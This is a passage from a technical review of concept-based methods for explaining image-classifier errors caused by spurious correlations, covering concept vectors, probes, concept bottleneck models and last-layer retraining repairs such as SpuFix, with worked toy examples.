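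These scores show that the method finds the planted association, but not that the association caused each error. The models also mislabelled 26% of the dogs with a chair. If the two sets of pictures are otherwise comparable, and adding a chair never makes a right answer wrong, then adding one would have corrected only about 43% of the errors on dogs without a chair. The search returned "chair" for 98% of those errors. For snow, the two figures are closer, at about 73% and 100%.

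This is probably because the search works in the penultimate layer, where a given amount of "chair" changes the gap between two classes equally in every picture. The search will therefore tend to pick the same concepts for every picture with the same true and wrong classes, except where the limits rule them out.

The limits make a difference. When half the training pictures of dogs included water and half included a bed, the one-at-a-time version suggested adding both concepts even to a picture that already had water. With the limits, the score for "water" dropped in that picture, and the score for "bed" dropped in a picture with a bed.

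A test with a known cause is more convincing for single pictures. Abid and colleagues gradually turned 25 photographs of green Granny Smith apples grey until a network stopped recognising them. The score for adding "greenness" rose as the colour faded. Since nothing else had changed, the loss of colour must have caused the errors.

In medical images, the cause is harder to establish. The researchers trained a network to recognise 114 skin conditions, and its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 pictures of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark ones. For 23 of 24 mistakes on dark skin, the search ranked "dark skin type" among the top three concepts to remove. GradCAM++, a popular heat-map method, did not reveal this. Skin colour is a plausible cause given the training data, but the network was right only 20% of the time overall, so it would probably have made many of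 these mistakes on light skin too.

The method also depends on its list of concepts. When Abid and colleagues deleted "snow" from the list, the top suggestions for the dogs became "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". "Mountain" is a useful hint, but someone who didn't already know about the snow might spend a long time investigating an unhelpful suggestion such as "headlight".

### One corrective step for every error

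Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, find concepts automatically instead of starting from a list, then look for those that distinguish a class's false negatives from its false positives. If the network relies on jets of water to recognise fireboats, the fireboats it misses (false negatives) should tend to lack a jet, and the fountains it labels "fireboat" (false positives) should tend to have one.

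The method cuts the pictures that the network assigns to a class into small patches and runs the patches through the network. It then approximates the table of activations $A$ by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, $A \approx UW^\top$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. Because no amount can be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts such as waves or leaves.

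For every misclassified picture, the method then takes one step that would correct the answer. It leaves the network's weights alone and changes the picture's activations $a$:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(h(a), y)$$

where $h$ is the rest of the network, $y$ is the true class and $d$ is the step size. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is active in $a$ and 0 if it isn't. The score averages how often the step adds the concept to false negatives and removes it from false positives:

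$$S_k = \tfrac12\Big(\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{FN}}\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big]}_{E_{\text{FN}}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{FP}}\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]}_{E_{\text{FP}}}\Big)$$

Suppose the network misses ten fireboats, and the jet is active in two of them before the step and nine after it. The network also labels 20 fountains "fireboat", and the jet is active in 18 of them before the step and four after it. The jet's share of active images rises by 0.7 in the first group and falls by 0.7 in the second, so both halves of its score are 0.7 and the jet scores 0.7. A hull that is already active in eight of the ten missed fireboats can become active in at most two more, so it scores low.

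Vitry and colleagues set the threshold at 0.55 on Waterbirds because the most typical patches for concepts that scored above it were mostly background. The concepts included bamboo for "landbird" and waves for "waterbird". The researchers then removed every concept above the threshold from each test picture's activations, without retraining the network.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | High-scoring concepts removed | Same number of random concepts removed |
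| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that these concepts contributed to the errors. It corresponds to about a third of the errors in the worst group, so the rest have other causes or remain after this kind of removal. The 10.4-point gain on CelebA is less certain, because the results of removing random concepts varied from run to run by 17.9 points either way.

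The high-scoring concepts on CelebA also matched the gender labels only weakly. They showed features such as hair length, lips and eye make-up. Vitry and colleagues suggest that small patches can't capture gender as a whole, only features that partly indicate it.

On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, removing the concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which pictures the method used to find them. Removing random concepts lowered it further, so the method had found something relevant. The concepts probably mixed colour with the shape of the digit, so removing the colour also damaged the information about shape.

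The score describes a group of errors and can't be used to tell which of them a concept caused. With two classes and a linear final layer, the corrective step points in the same direction for every false negative, towards the weights of the true class and away from those of the other. If the step is large, the concepts active afterwards should be nearly the same in all of these pictures, so the score mainly reflects which concepts were active beforehand. That would fit the finding that the score's reliability increased with step size and then levelled off.

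The score can also be high for a legitimate feature. If a quay hid the hulls of most of the missed fireboats, the corrective step would add "hull" to them, much as it adds a missing jet. The method assumes that false negatives usually show the defining features of their class. Like other methods that start from errors, it also needs enough of them.

### Sets of concepts that suffice or are needed

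The methods described so far score each concept separately. Canizales and colleagues instead look for two kinds of sets of concepts. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set that is enough to keep the model's answer when other concepts are erased. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it has the same effect.

Suppose the jet in the fountain picture with the sculpture is stronger, at 3 instead of 1. The gap is now 3.6 + 3.5 − 3.0 = 4.1 in favour of "fireboat". Erasing the jet leaves a gap of 0.5 and erasing the hull leaves 0.6, so only erasing both corrects the label. There are two abductive explanations, {jet} and {hull}, because either is enough to outweigh the basin. The only contrastive explanation is {jet, hull}. Someone who removed only one concept at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

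Finding these sets in a real network takes a large search, since a vocabulary of 150 concepts has $2^{150}$ subsets. For each candidate set, the method converts the picture's list of numbers into CLIP's space, erases the chosen concepts, converts the result back and checks the label. To save time, it assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the label from the original to a different one. It can then test whether a set is sufficient by erasing all the other concepts once.

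That shortcut can fail. In the first fountain picture, where the jet was only 1, keeping only the jet gives "fireboat" a lead of 1.2. The jet therefore seems sufficient, but restoring the basin turns the lead into a deficit of 1.8. Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. The original answer stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the model and the kind of picture. They also prove that the shortcut gives correct contrastive explanations even if the assumption is false.

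They applied the method to CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, on everyday and satellite pictures. For trucks that a ResNet18 had mislabelled, a search limited to two concepts at a time found an average of 614 abductive and 401 contrastive explanations per picture with one erasure technique. But a few explanations recur in many pictures, and ten or fewer were enough to cover every picture in most of the groups they studied. Short explanations applied to more pictures than long ones.

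The results depend a good deal on how one erases a concept. Canizales and colleagues compared three techniques:

- *Ortho* makes the smallest change that sets the erased concepts to zero and keeps the strength of all the others.
- *SpLiCE* rebuilds the list from a small number of concepts and leaves out the erased ones.
- *LEACE* uses training data to find a small change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

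For the mislabelled trucks, the concept whose erasure most often changed the answer was "taxi" with Ortho (55% of pictures), "van" with SpLiCE (65%) and "civic" with LEACE (75%). These are all vehicles, if "civic" refers to the Honda. For deer that a VGG19 labelled "car", the top concepts had no common theme across methods. With LEACE, erasing "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the answer in every picture. With Ortho, the top concepts were "wild", "lion", "pasture" and "extinct", each of which changed the answer in 80% of pictures. It is hard to see why removing "wild" should stop a network from mistaking a deer for a car. All the reported shares for this group are multiples of 20%, so it may contain as few as five pictures.

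A contrastive explanation also requires only that the answer change. Erasing "wild" might have changed the answer from "car" to another wrong label. The search by Abid and colleagues avoids this because it targets the true class.

### Why attributions disagree

In the fountain picture with the strong jet and the sculpture, the two concepts contribute 3.6 and 3.5 points to the gap, regardless of which is removed first. Removing either one alone does not change the label, so a test based on labels misses both concepts, but the attribution defined above detects them.

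Attribution becomes ambiguous if concepts interact, as they can in earlier layers. One network might add 4 points to "fireboat" only if a picture shows both a jet and a railing, while another adds the same 4 points if it shows either one. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of jet and railing, the first network adds $4ab$ and the second adds $4(a+b-ab)$. Both concepts are present, with $a = b = 1$.

| How to measure a concept's effect | Both needed | Either enough |
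| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove it from the full picture | 4 for each | 0 for each |
| Add it to a picture with neither | 0 for each | 4 for each |
| Average its effect while both grow from 0 to 1 | 2 for each | 2 for each |

All of these figures are correct. The first row shows what would have prevented the error, and the second shows what would have been enough to produce it. Visser and colleagues use the third approach, integrated gradients, for their beagle and foxhound scores. Its scores always add up to the total effect, here 4, but they can't be used to tell the two networks apart. In the penultimate layer, there are no such interactions in the logits, so all three approaches give the same scores.

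Overlapping directions cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose a network represents "fireman" as the direction (1, 0) and "helmet" as (0.8, 0.6), and a picture's list is (1, 0). Visser and colleagues remove a concept by subtracting the part of the list that lies along its direction. Removing "helmet" gives (0.36, −0.48), which also cuts the strength of "fireman" from 1 to 0.36. The Ortho technique keeps "fireman" at 1 but must move the list to (1, −1.33). This produces a fireman with a strong "opposite of helmet", which may not correspond to anything in a photograph.

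### Edits that match no real picture

All three methods rely on internal edits, but they support different conclusions.

| Method | What it explains | Source of the concepts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abid and colleagues | One picture, or a batch with one shared correction | A list with example pictures | A small change that favours the right label |
| Vitry and colleagues | All the errors of a class together | Patches, which people name afterwards | A ranking of concepts that may cause errors |
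| Canizales and colleagues | One picture at a time, then counts over many | A list of 150 to 300 words | Sets that keep or change the label |

An edit may produce a list of numbers that no picture would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive for natural inputs but become active after an edit and influence the output. The answer might then change for a reason unrelated to the original error. Abid and colleagues' limits reduce this risk, but they apply to each concept separately, so a combination of individually realistic amounts can still be unrealistic. *MANCE* (2026) argues that edits should follow the shape of the region that natural activations occupy. Its method estimates that region only locally and is limited by the quality of that estimate.

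Canizales and colleagues checked some of their explanations against edited pictures. They took pictures of ships, deer, cars and frogs that the models had labelled correctly and found sets of concepts, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship, that changed the answer when erased inside the model. Then they used an image generator to remove the same things from the pictures, for example by replacing the sea with dirt or grass. The models still gave the original answer for 96% of the edited pictures.

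The edited pictures still had positive values for the concepts the researchers had removed. Canizales and colleagues conclude that the networks infer "sea" from other cues, which presumably include the ship. An internal edit can remove "sea" and keep the ship's other features, which is hard to do in a photograph. So the internal result may correctly describe what the last layer uses but poorly predict what would happen if the sea were absent.

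When a model labels a peafowl "fire truck", the more direct test is to paint out the firemen in one copy of the picture and an equally large piece of the background in another, then run the model on both. If only the first edit restores "peafowl", the firemen were needed for the error. If neither does, the firemen and something else, such as a red door, may each have been enough to cause the error, so the next edit should remove both.

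## Whether a concept score measures what its name says

TCAV and the search by Abid and colleagues both start with a linear classifier, often called a probe, trained on example pictures of a concept. A probe can learn a spurious association in the same way as the network it examines. If most of its horse pictures show a pasture, it can recognise them by the grass. The concept activation vector is then called "horse", but it and every score that uses it partly measure grass.

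### A "fireman" vector that partly detects trucks

Suppose, in an invented example, that a layer holds only two numbers, which measure how much fireman and how much truck an image contains. The network's weights for "fire truck" are −1 for the fireman and 5 for the truck, so a fireman without a truck slightly lowers the fire truck score. An auditor who doesn't know these weights trains a probe to find a "fireman" vector, using photographs of firemen that all also contain a truck and random photographs that contain neither. The two groups lie at (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the probe finds the direction (0.71, 0.71) and classifies all of these photographs correctly.

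The sensitivity of "fire truck" to this vector is 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 5 = 2.8. It is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.0 and firemen look like a cause of the label "fire truck", even though the sensitivity to firemen alone is −1.

Kim and colleagues test significance by retraining the vector against different random photographs, but this would not detect the mistake. The score would be about 1.0 every time, because the photographs of firemen, which contain the trucks, stay the same. The vector does have a consistent meaning, which is "fireman with truck".

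Better negative examples solve the problem. If the auditor replaces the random photographs with ones of trucks without firemen, the groups lie at (1, 1) and (0, 1). The truck no longer separates them, so the probe finds the direction (1, 0) and the sensitivity is −1, which is correct. But this only works if the auditor thinks of the truck. Real photographs of firemen also contain streets, smoke, hoses and helmets, and the auditor needs negative examples that show each of these without firemen.

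### Vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such companions. They trained vectors for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of a ResNet50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. Then they built a deliberately wrong vector for each object:

1. Train an ordinary vector, for example for "horse".
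2. Run it on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a new vector to separate these 50 false positives from other pictures without horses.

The new vector was never trained on pictures of horses. Yet these false-positive vectors separated pictures with the object from pictures without it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary vectors and 50% for guessing. That average is above the 70% threshold that Abid and colleagues set for keeping a concept.

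The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. But the procedure makes some similarity likely, because the ordinary vector selects the false positives and both vectors use the same negative pictures.

A false positive does not always indicate a spurious association, either. Many of the false positives for "dog" showed other animals, so the new vector may have learned fur or legs, which dogs do have. The false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, which are not part of a car.

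A more direct test is to keep the object and replace the background with a random one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call accuracy on these pictures "hard accuracy". For the ordinary vectors, accuracy fell from 83% on normal pictures to 55% on the edited ones, which is little better than guessing, though part of the drop may be because the edited pictures look unnatural. For vectors trained with outlines of the object, accuracy fell only from 63% to 59%. These vectors depended less on the background but were much less accurate on normal pictures.

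Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose two other measures. The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 16% for ordinary vectors and 23% for those trained with outlines. *Augmentation robustness* measures whether the vector's reading stays the same when someone flips the picture, removes its colour, adds noise or changes its background:

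$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\|\Delta z_i\|}$$

where $v$ is the vector, scaled to length one, and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the layer's numbers for picture $i$. Ordinary vectors scored 0.94 for a changed background, but this is less impressive than it sounds. In a layer with many thousands of numbers, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given change, so it would score close to 1 while measuring nothing. Robustness is therefore useful only alongside a measure of whether the vector detects the concept at all.

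A small step along the "dog" vector raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, but it raised the probability of most other classes only about half the time. So the vector contained something specific to dogs, mixed with other things.

### Correlations in the pictures used for an audit

A probe can also make a model appear to rely on something absent from its training data. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions using pictures that did not show the round edge of a microscope lens. They then added the lens edge to some of the pictures used to audit the network, mostly ones of melanoma. Although the network stayed the same, as the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share of the total importance that a linear probe gave to 18 concepts and diagnoses rose to as much as 12%.

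This is probably because the network's last layers contain much information about melanoma. When melanoma and the lens nearly always appear together, a probe can predict the lens by detecting melanoma. A probe's success in predicting a concept from a layer is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that concept.

Rane and colleagues propose dividing the variation in a layer among all the concepts and the class label at once. If two concepts could explain the same variation, their method, ICON, assigns it to the one that contributes more. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the unused lens. In networks that had learned to use the lens, its share of the variation in the final logits rose with their reliance on it, up to 43%.

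The researchers also tested ICON on simulated pictures for which they could calculate the right answer. In the layer before the logits, ICON's error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, which is still substantial but clearly better than the best alternative's 0.39. The rule for shared variation could also credit the wrong concept if a network uses the weaker of two correlated cues.

### Concepts that stand in for one another

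A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the network instead of using probes. It first predicts named concepts, such as "black bill", and then uses those predictions to choose the class. People label each training picture with the concepts it shows, but usually not with their positions, so the model can learn to predict one concept from another.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found that concept scores in bird and traffic sign models can depend on something other than the named concept. When they edited the bill out of a bird picture, the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. It still predicted two of the three after they removed the whole head. The digits 1 and 2 often appear together on traffic signs. Erasing the 2 changed the predictions for both digits, while erasing the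 1 hardly changed either.

They then generated pictures of simple 3D shapes so they could control the correlation between the shapes. A model trained on pictures where a ring and a many-sided ball always appeared together was tested on pictures where the two varied independently. It recognised the ring 99.5% of the time, but the ball only 43% of the time. The ring seems to be easier to learn, so this looks like the effect described by the training view, but here it affects the concepts that are supposed to explain the model. At a correlation of 0.94, giving extra weight to training pictures with only one of the shapes raised accuracy on the ball from 72% to 81%.

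An ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem, because it had the same correlation as the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point about tests of classifiers in general.

A concept score can depend on unrelated parts of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, used drawings in which each position held a square or a triangle, chosen independently of the others. They then used an algorithm to change everything in the drawing except the shape that a concept referred to. These changes could shift the model's predictions by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks.

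Those changes were designed to fool the network and had no size limit, so they don't show how it behaves on ordinary pictures. A milder test on bird photographs is more relevant. Covering the body part that a concept described changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, presumably from the colour of the body. The difference was larger for objects in everyday scenes (0.144 against 0.095). Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions more stable, which fits the results of Heidemann and colleagues.

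A concept bottleneck model might label a photo of a peafowl "fire truck" and list "fireman" among the concepts present. It might have inferred the fireman from a red door in the photo, so the list would not prove that it had detected one.

### Changing the score without changing the model

Concept scores also depend on the exact pictures used as examples of the concept. In 2021, Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge showed that small, carefully chosen changes to these pictures can alter a TCAV result. They could make polka dots appear important for recognising zebras, or stripes appear unimportant, without changing the classifier. An auditor who gets example pictures from someone with an interest in the result therefore has to trust the pictures as well as the model.

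Scores vary even when nobody tampers with them. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this instability to how TCAV counts pictures. TCAV counts a picture fully if its sensitivity is 0.001 and not at all if it is −0.001. In the penultimate layer, where all pictures have the same sensitivity, a slightly different set of examples could flip the score from 0 to 1. The paper replaces this jump with a smooth curve, which can make the score a calibrated probability that the concept raises the model's output. This should make repeated audits agree more often, but they could still agree on the wrong concept, since a smooth score would also be high in the fireman example.

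### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. In the experiments of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, TCAV detected a model's reliance on a visible tag when the tag was one of the concepts tested. When the tag wasn't tested, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same as those for a model that didn't rely on it. TCAV had trouble detecting reliance on a blurred background even when the researchers tested for it.

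The paper also includes a study in which 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told of cues | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
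| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and had been warned about the cues rejected the faulty model. People who hadn't been warned gave it a 3 when they saw heat maps or TCAV scores, and a 4 when they saw no explanation. This suggests that the explanations raised some doubt, though not enough for them to reject the model.

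TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, which often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it. Later results from Rane and colleagues suggest that this advantage depends on the audit pictures and can disappear when a harmless concept is strongly correlated with the class.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* used a trained classifier in place of a person to tell from explanations whether a model relied on a small square in the corner of the picture. The classifier was right 80% of the time with heat maps, 89% with influential training pictures and 72% with extracted concepts. However, it had trained on explanations from many models with the same cue, so it was closer to a person who knows what to look for than to one who doesn't.

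A more recent user study, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), doesn't test unsuspected cues either. Participants marked spurious concepts in two kinds of interpretable model. They were told that such models learn shortcuts and were given the example of wolves in snow. For one kind of model, the researchers had also added some suspicious concepts to the list.

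Searching a very large vocabulary is probably more promising than hoping that someone notices a missing cue. BEE, the method of Păduraru and colleagues, ranks hundreds of thousands of phrases, so nobody has to suspect a cue such as firemen in advance. ICON instead reports how much of the variation in a layer the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the list lacks an important cue, that the network uses the object itself, or that it represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't detect.

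### How to check a vector

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) argue for checking concept vectors for these weaknesses rather than abandoning them. They call a vector entangled if it also gives higher values to pictures of a different concept than to pictures without that other concept. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts to look for unexpected overlap. An auditor interested in firemen would also train vectors for "truck", "street" and "helmet" as controls. If the "fireman" vector gives high values to pictures of trucks without firemen, its TCAV score can't show whether the model relies on firemen or on trucks.

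In a skin-cancer example, Nicolson and colleagues found that entangled concepts made the results impossible to interpret, and that choosing different negative pictures could substantially change what a vector measured. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether a vector depends on position, since a vector trained on stripes at the left of a picture may not represent stripes in general.

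Another option is to correct the vectors after training. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the directions of correlated concepts so that they are closer to right angles. In tests on faces and artificial birds, removing one concept then had less effect on the others. But directions at right angles don't necessarily match their names. In the fireman example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, but neither is "fireman". The method is therefore also meant to keep each direction aligned with its concept, which still depends on the labelled examples.

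The best check is to change real or generated pictures. In the two-number example, adding a fireman without a truck would lower the "fire truck" score by 1, which would show that the vector is faulty. An entangled vector can't explain the peafowl errors, because the pictures that Păduraru and colleagues generated showed firemen but no truck. An image generator has its own associations and might add smoke or red equipment along with the firemen. But people can see and remove such things in a picture much more easily than they can find and remove unwanted associations in a layer's direction.

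### Which findings depend on concept vectors

The errors researchers have demonstrated with pictures would remain even if every concept vector were mislabelled. Classifiers call graffiti without a train "freight car", and they label a picture of a grey whale "great white shark" when a baseball is pasted beside the whale. The comparison of older and newer weights on the peafowl pictures doesn't depend on concept vectors either, so it still supports the training view.

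The gains from removing concepts are also fairly reliable, because the directions that Vitry and colleagues removed on Waterbirds must have contributed to the errors, even if "bamboo" or "waves" is an inaccurate name for them.

Claims that a named concept contributed a certain amount to a decision are much weaker without a test on pictures, because a correctly calculated score may still have the wrong name. This uncertainty affects the TCAV scores for aneurysms and Abid and colleagues' explanations of single errors, and it may affect the link that Amjad and colleagues found between overlapping concept directions and confused labels. If their example pictures of people often included backpacks, the directions for people and backpacks could overlap for that reason alone.

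The same doubt applies to part of the multi-use explanation of the baseball error. Pasting in a baseball shows that the ball changes the label, but the claim that one detector responds to both stitching and teeth depends on how people interpret the network's internal features.

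## Whether removing the concept from the decision removes the errors

Each explanation of these errors suggests a different repair. If the last layer gives a jet of water too much weight for "fireboat", adjusting that layer should correct the mislabelled fountains. If the training pictures show too few fountains with jets, adding some should help. But if one detector responds to both the jet and the boat, changing the last layer can't separate them, and earlier layers have to change too. Researchers have tried all three repairs, mostly to get better classifiers, but their results are also evidence about where the errors come from.

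### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks usually learn to recognise the object well enough but give the background too much weight in the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only that layer from scratch, using a small set of pictures in which the concept does not predict the class. For Waterbirds, this set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.

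| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

This was about as good as the best methods available in 2022, some of which required a background label for every training picture. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training pictures, where the background usually predicts the correct class.

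Kirichenko and colleagues tested more directly what a network had learned by removing the backgrounds. They trained it on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the pairing of bird and background, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When the birds were shown on plain grey, the figure rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on grey. So the network could recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them. The logits for a whole picture were also roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the gap formula assumes.

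This is some evidence against the theory that a strong cue stops a network from learning the object, but these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that joined an easy handwritten digit to a harder picture. When each digit always appeared with the same class of picture in training, a new last layer could still identify the harder picture accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training images broke this pattern, it could identify all three. A cue without exceptions can therefore stop a network from learning the object, at least when the object is much harder to learn than the cue.

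### New weights or better-balanced pictures

Deep feature reweighting changes both the last layer's weights and the mix of pictures used to fit them. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated which change matters. Earlier work had found that refitting the last layer on new pictures helped even when they had the same imbalance as the training set, which would suggest that something had gone wrong when the layer was first trained.

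Their first guess was that training squeezes all the pictures of a class towards a single point in the penultimate layer, and that the common combinations determine where that point lies. New pictures would not be squeezed, so a layer fitted to them might be fairer. The experiments did not support this, because on four datasets the squeezing did not seem to happen within the usual length of training.

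The balance between groups of pictures explained the results much better. Retraining the last layer did much better than ordinary training when this balance improved, but no better when it stayed the same. Two methods that had seemed to work without balanced groups turned out to balance them indirectly. One gives more weight to pictures that the original network handles badly, many of which show the rare combinations.

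So this repair changes only the last layer, but most of its benefit comes from the data. The training procedure may still contribute to the errors. The whitening method of Holstege and colleagues also refits only the last layer, and it helped on Waterbirds without any information about the backgrounds. An unbalanced set of pictures therefore allows other weights than the ones ordinary training finds.

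Retraining the last layer does less to correct ImageNet networks' well-known bias toward texture. When the shape and texture of a picture suggest different classes, a standard ResNet-50 goes by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on ImageNet pictures with their original textures removed, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Most of the increase to 81.4% therefore required different features, not just different weights in the last layer.

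### Features that mix the concept with the object

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the same repair on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. To get a balanced set, they pasted patches into some malignant pictures.

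| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on the previously worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. For both diagnoses, the retrained network was also much more accurate on images with a patch than on those without one, which would be surprising if it had stopped using the patches. Perhaps it had learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, in which case the balanced set had replaced one shortcut with another.

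Le and colleagues also looked at individual neurons. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of them, including ones that responded mainly to patches. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The last layer has only one weight for such a neuron, so it can't keep the lesion and drop the patch. (This evidence comes from activation maps, which the researchers warn may be inaccurate.)

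Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of this mixing to averaging. Many networks produce a grid of readings for each detector, with one reading per region of the picture, and average each grid into one number before the last layer. Suppose a detector responds to both hulls and jets, and its grid has four regions. A hull in one corner gives readings of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and a jet in the opposite corner gives 4, 0, 0 and 0. Both average to 1, so the last layer can't tell them apart, even though the grids differ.

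They measured the problem on images that join a photograph of the object to a digit, the misleading cue. They swapped each half for one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The object's share of the total change was 69.9% in an ordinary network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. It rose to 95.2% when they replaced the plain average with one whose weights depend on the image. A network trained without the correlation scored 95.6%, so the repair was nearly complete on this dataset.

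The dataset suits the method because the cue and the object are always in separate halves. On six datasets, the weighted average beat last-layer retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 points on pictures where the correlation fails, but the gain on Waterbirds was only 1.3. It had no advantage when the misleading cue was the colour of the digit itself. The mixing does occur, but this part of it seems to account for a fairly small share of the errors in more realistic pictures.

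### SpuFix and the logit of one class

SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, needs no new labels and no retraining. It starts from the components that their search of ImageNet had identified as spurious and subtracts their positive contributions from the logit of the class:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$. A picture with more feeder than the average hummingbird picture loses the contribution of the excess, and a picture with less is unaffected.

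In the toy classifier, suppose the average fireboat picture has a jet of 1. The fountain with a jet of 3 and a basin of 1 had scored 5.0 for "fireboat" and 4.4 for "fountain". Its excess jet contributes 2 × 2.0 = 4.0 to "fireboat", so SpuFix lowers that score to 1.0 and the fountain gets the right label. A fireboat with a hull of 1 and a jet of 3 falls from 8.5 to 4.5 for "fireboat", which is still higher than its 1.4 for "fountain". For a burst water main with only a jet of 3, SpuFix lowers "fireboat" from 6.0 to 2.0, but "fountain" scores 2.4, so the classifier replaces one wrong label with another.

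To apply SpuFix to a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in it that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training images, then remove the positive part in the same way.

| Network | Mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet50 used in the search | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet50 | 0.651 → 0.764 | 57.9% → 57.2% |
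| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 → 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 → 0.907 | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on 21k, then 1k | 0.910 → 0.913 | 87.0% → 87.0% |

The test favours the network in the top row, because its $\alpha$ values helped to select the test pictures and SpuFix subtracts those same values. That can't be the main reason for its gain, since Singla and Feizi's network wasn't used to select the pictures and improved almost as much. The other networks had less room to improve. They may also represent feeders or graffiti in ways that a single matched direction captures poorly.

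Some of the lost accuracy is on classes such as "puck", where context was often the only way to get the label right. Even after the repair, the network does worse (0.763) than an ordinary ResNet50 without any repair (0.851). Cutting off the known spurious components made less difference than training the same architecture differently, although the robust network's low overall accuracy probably explains part of this.

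### Adding the concept to other classes

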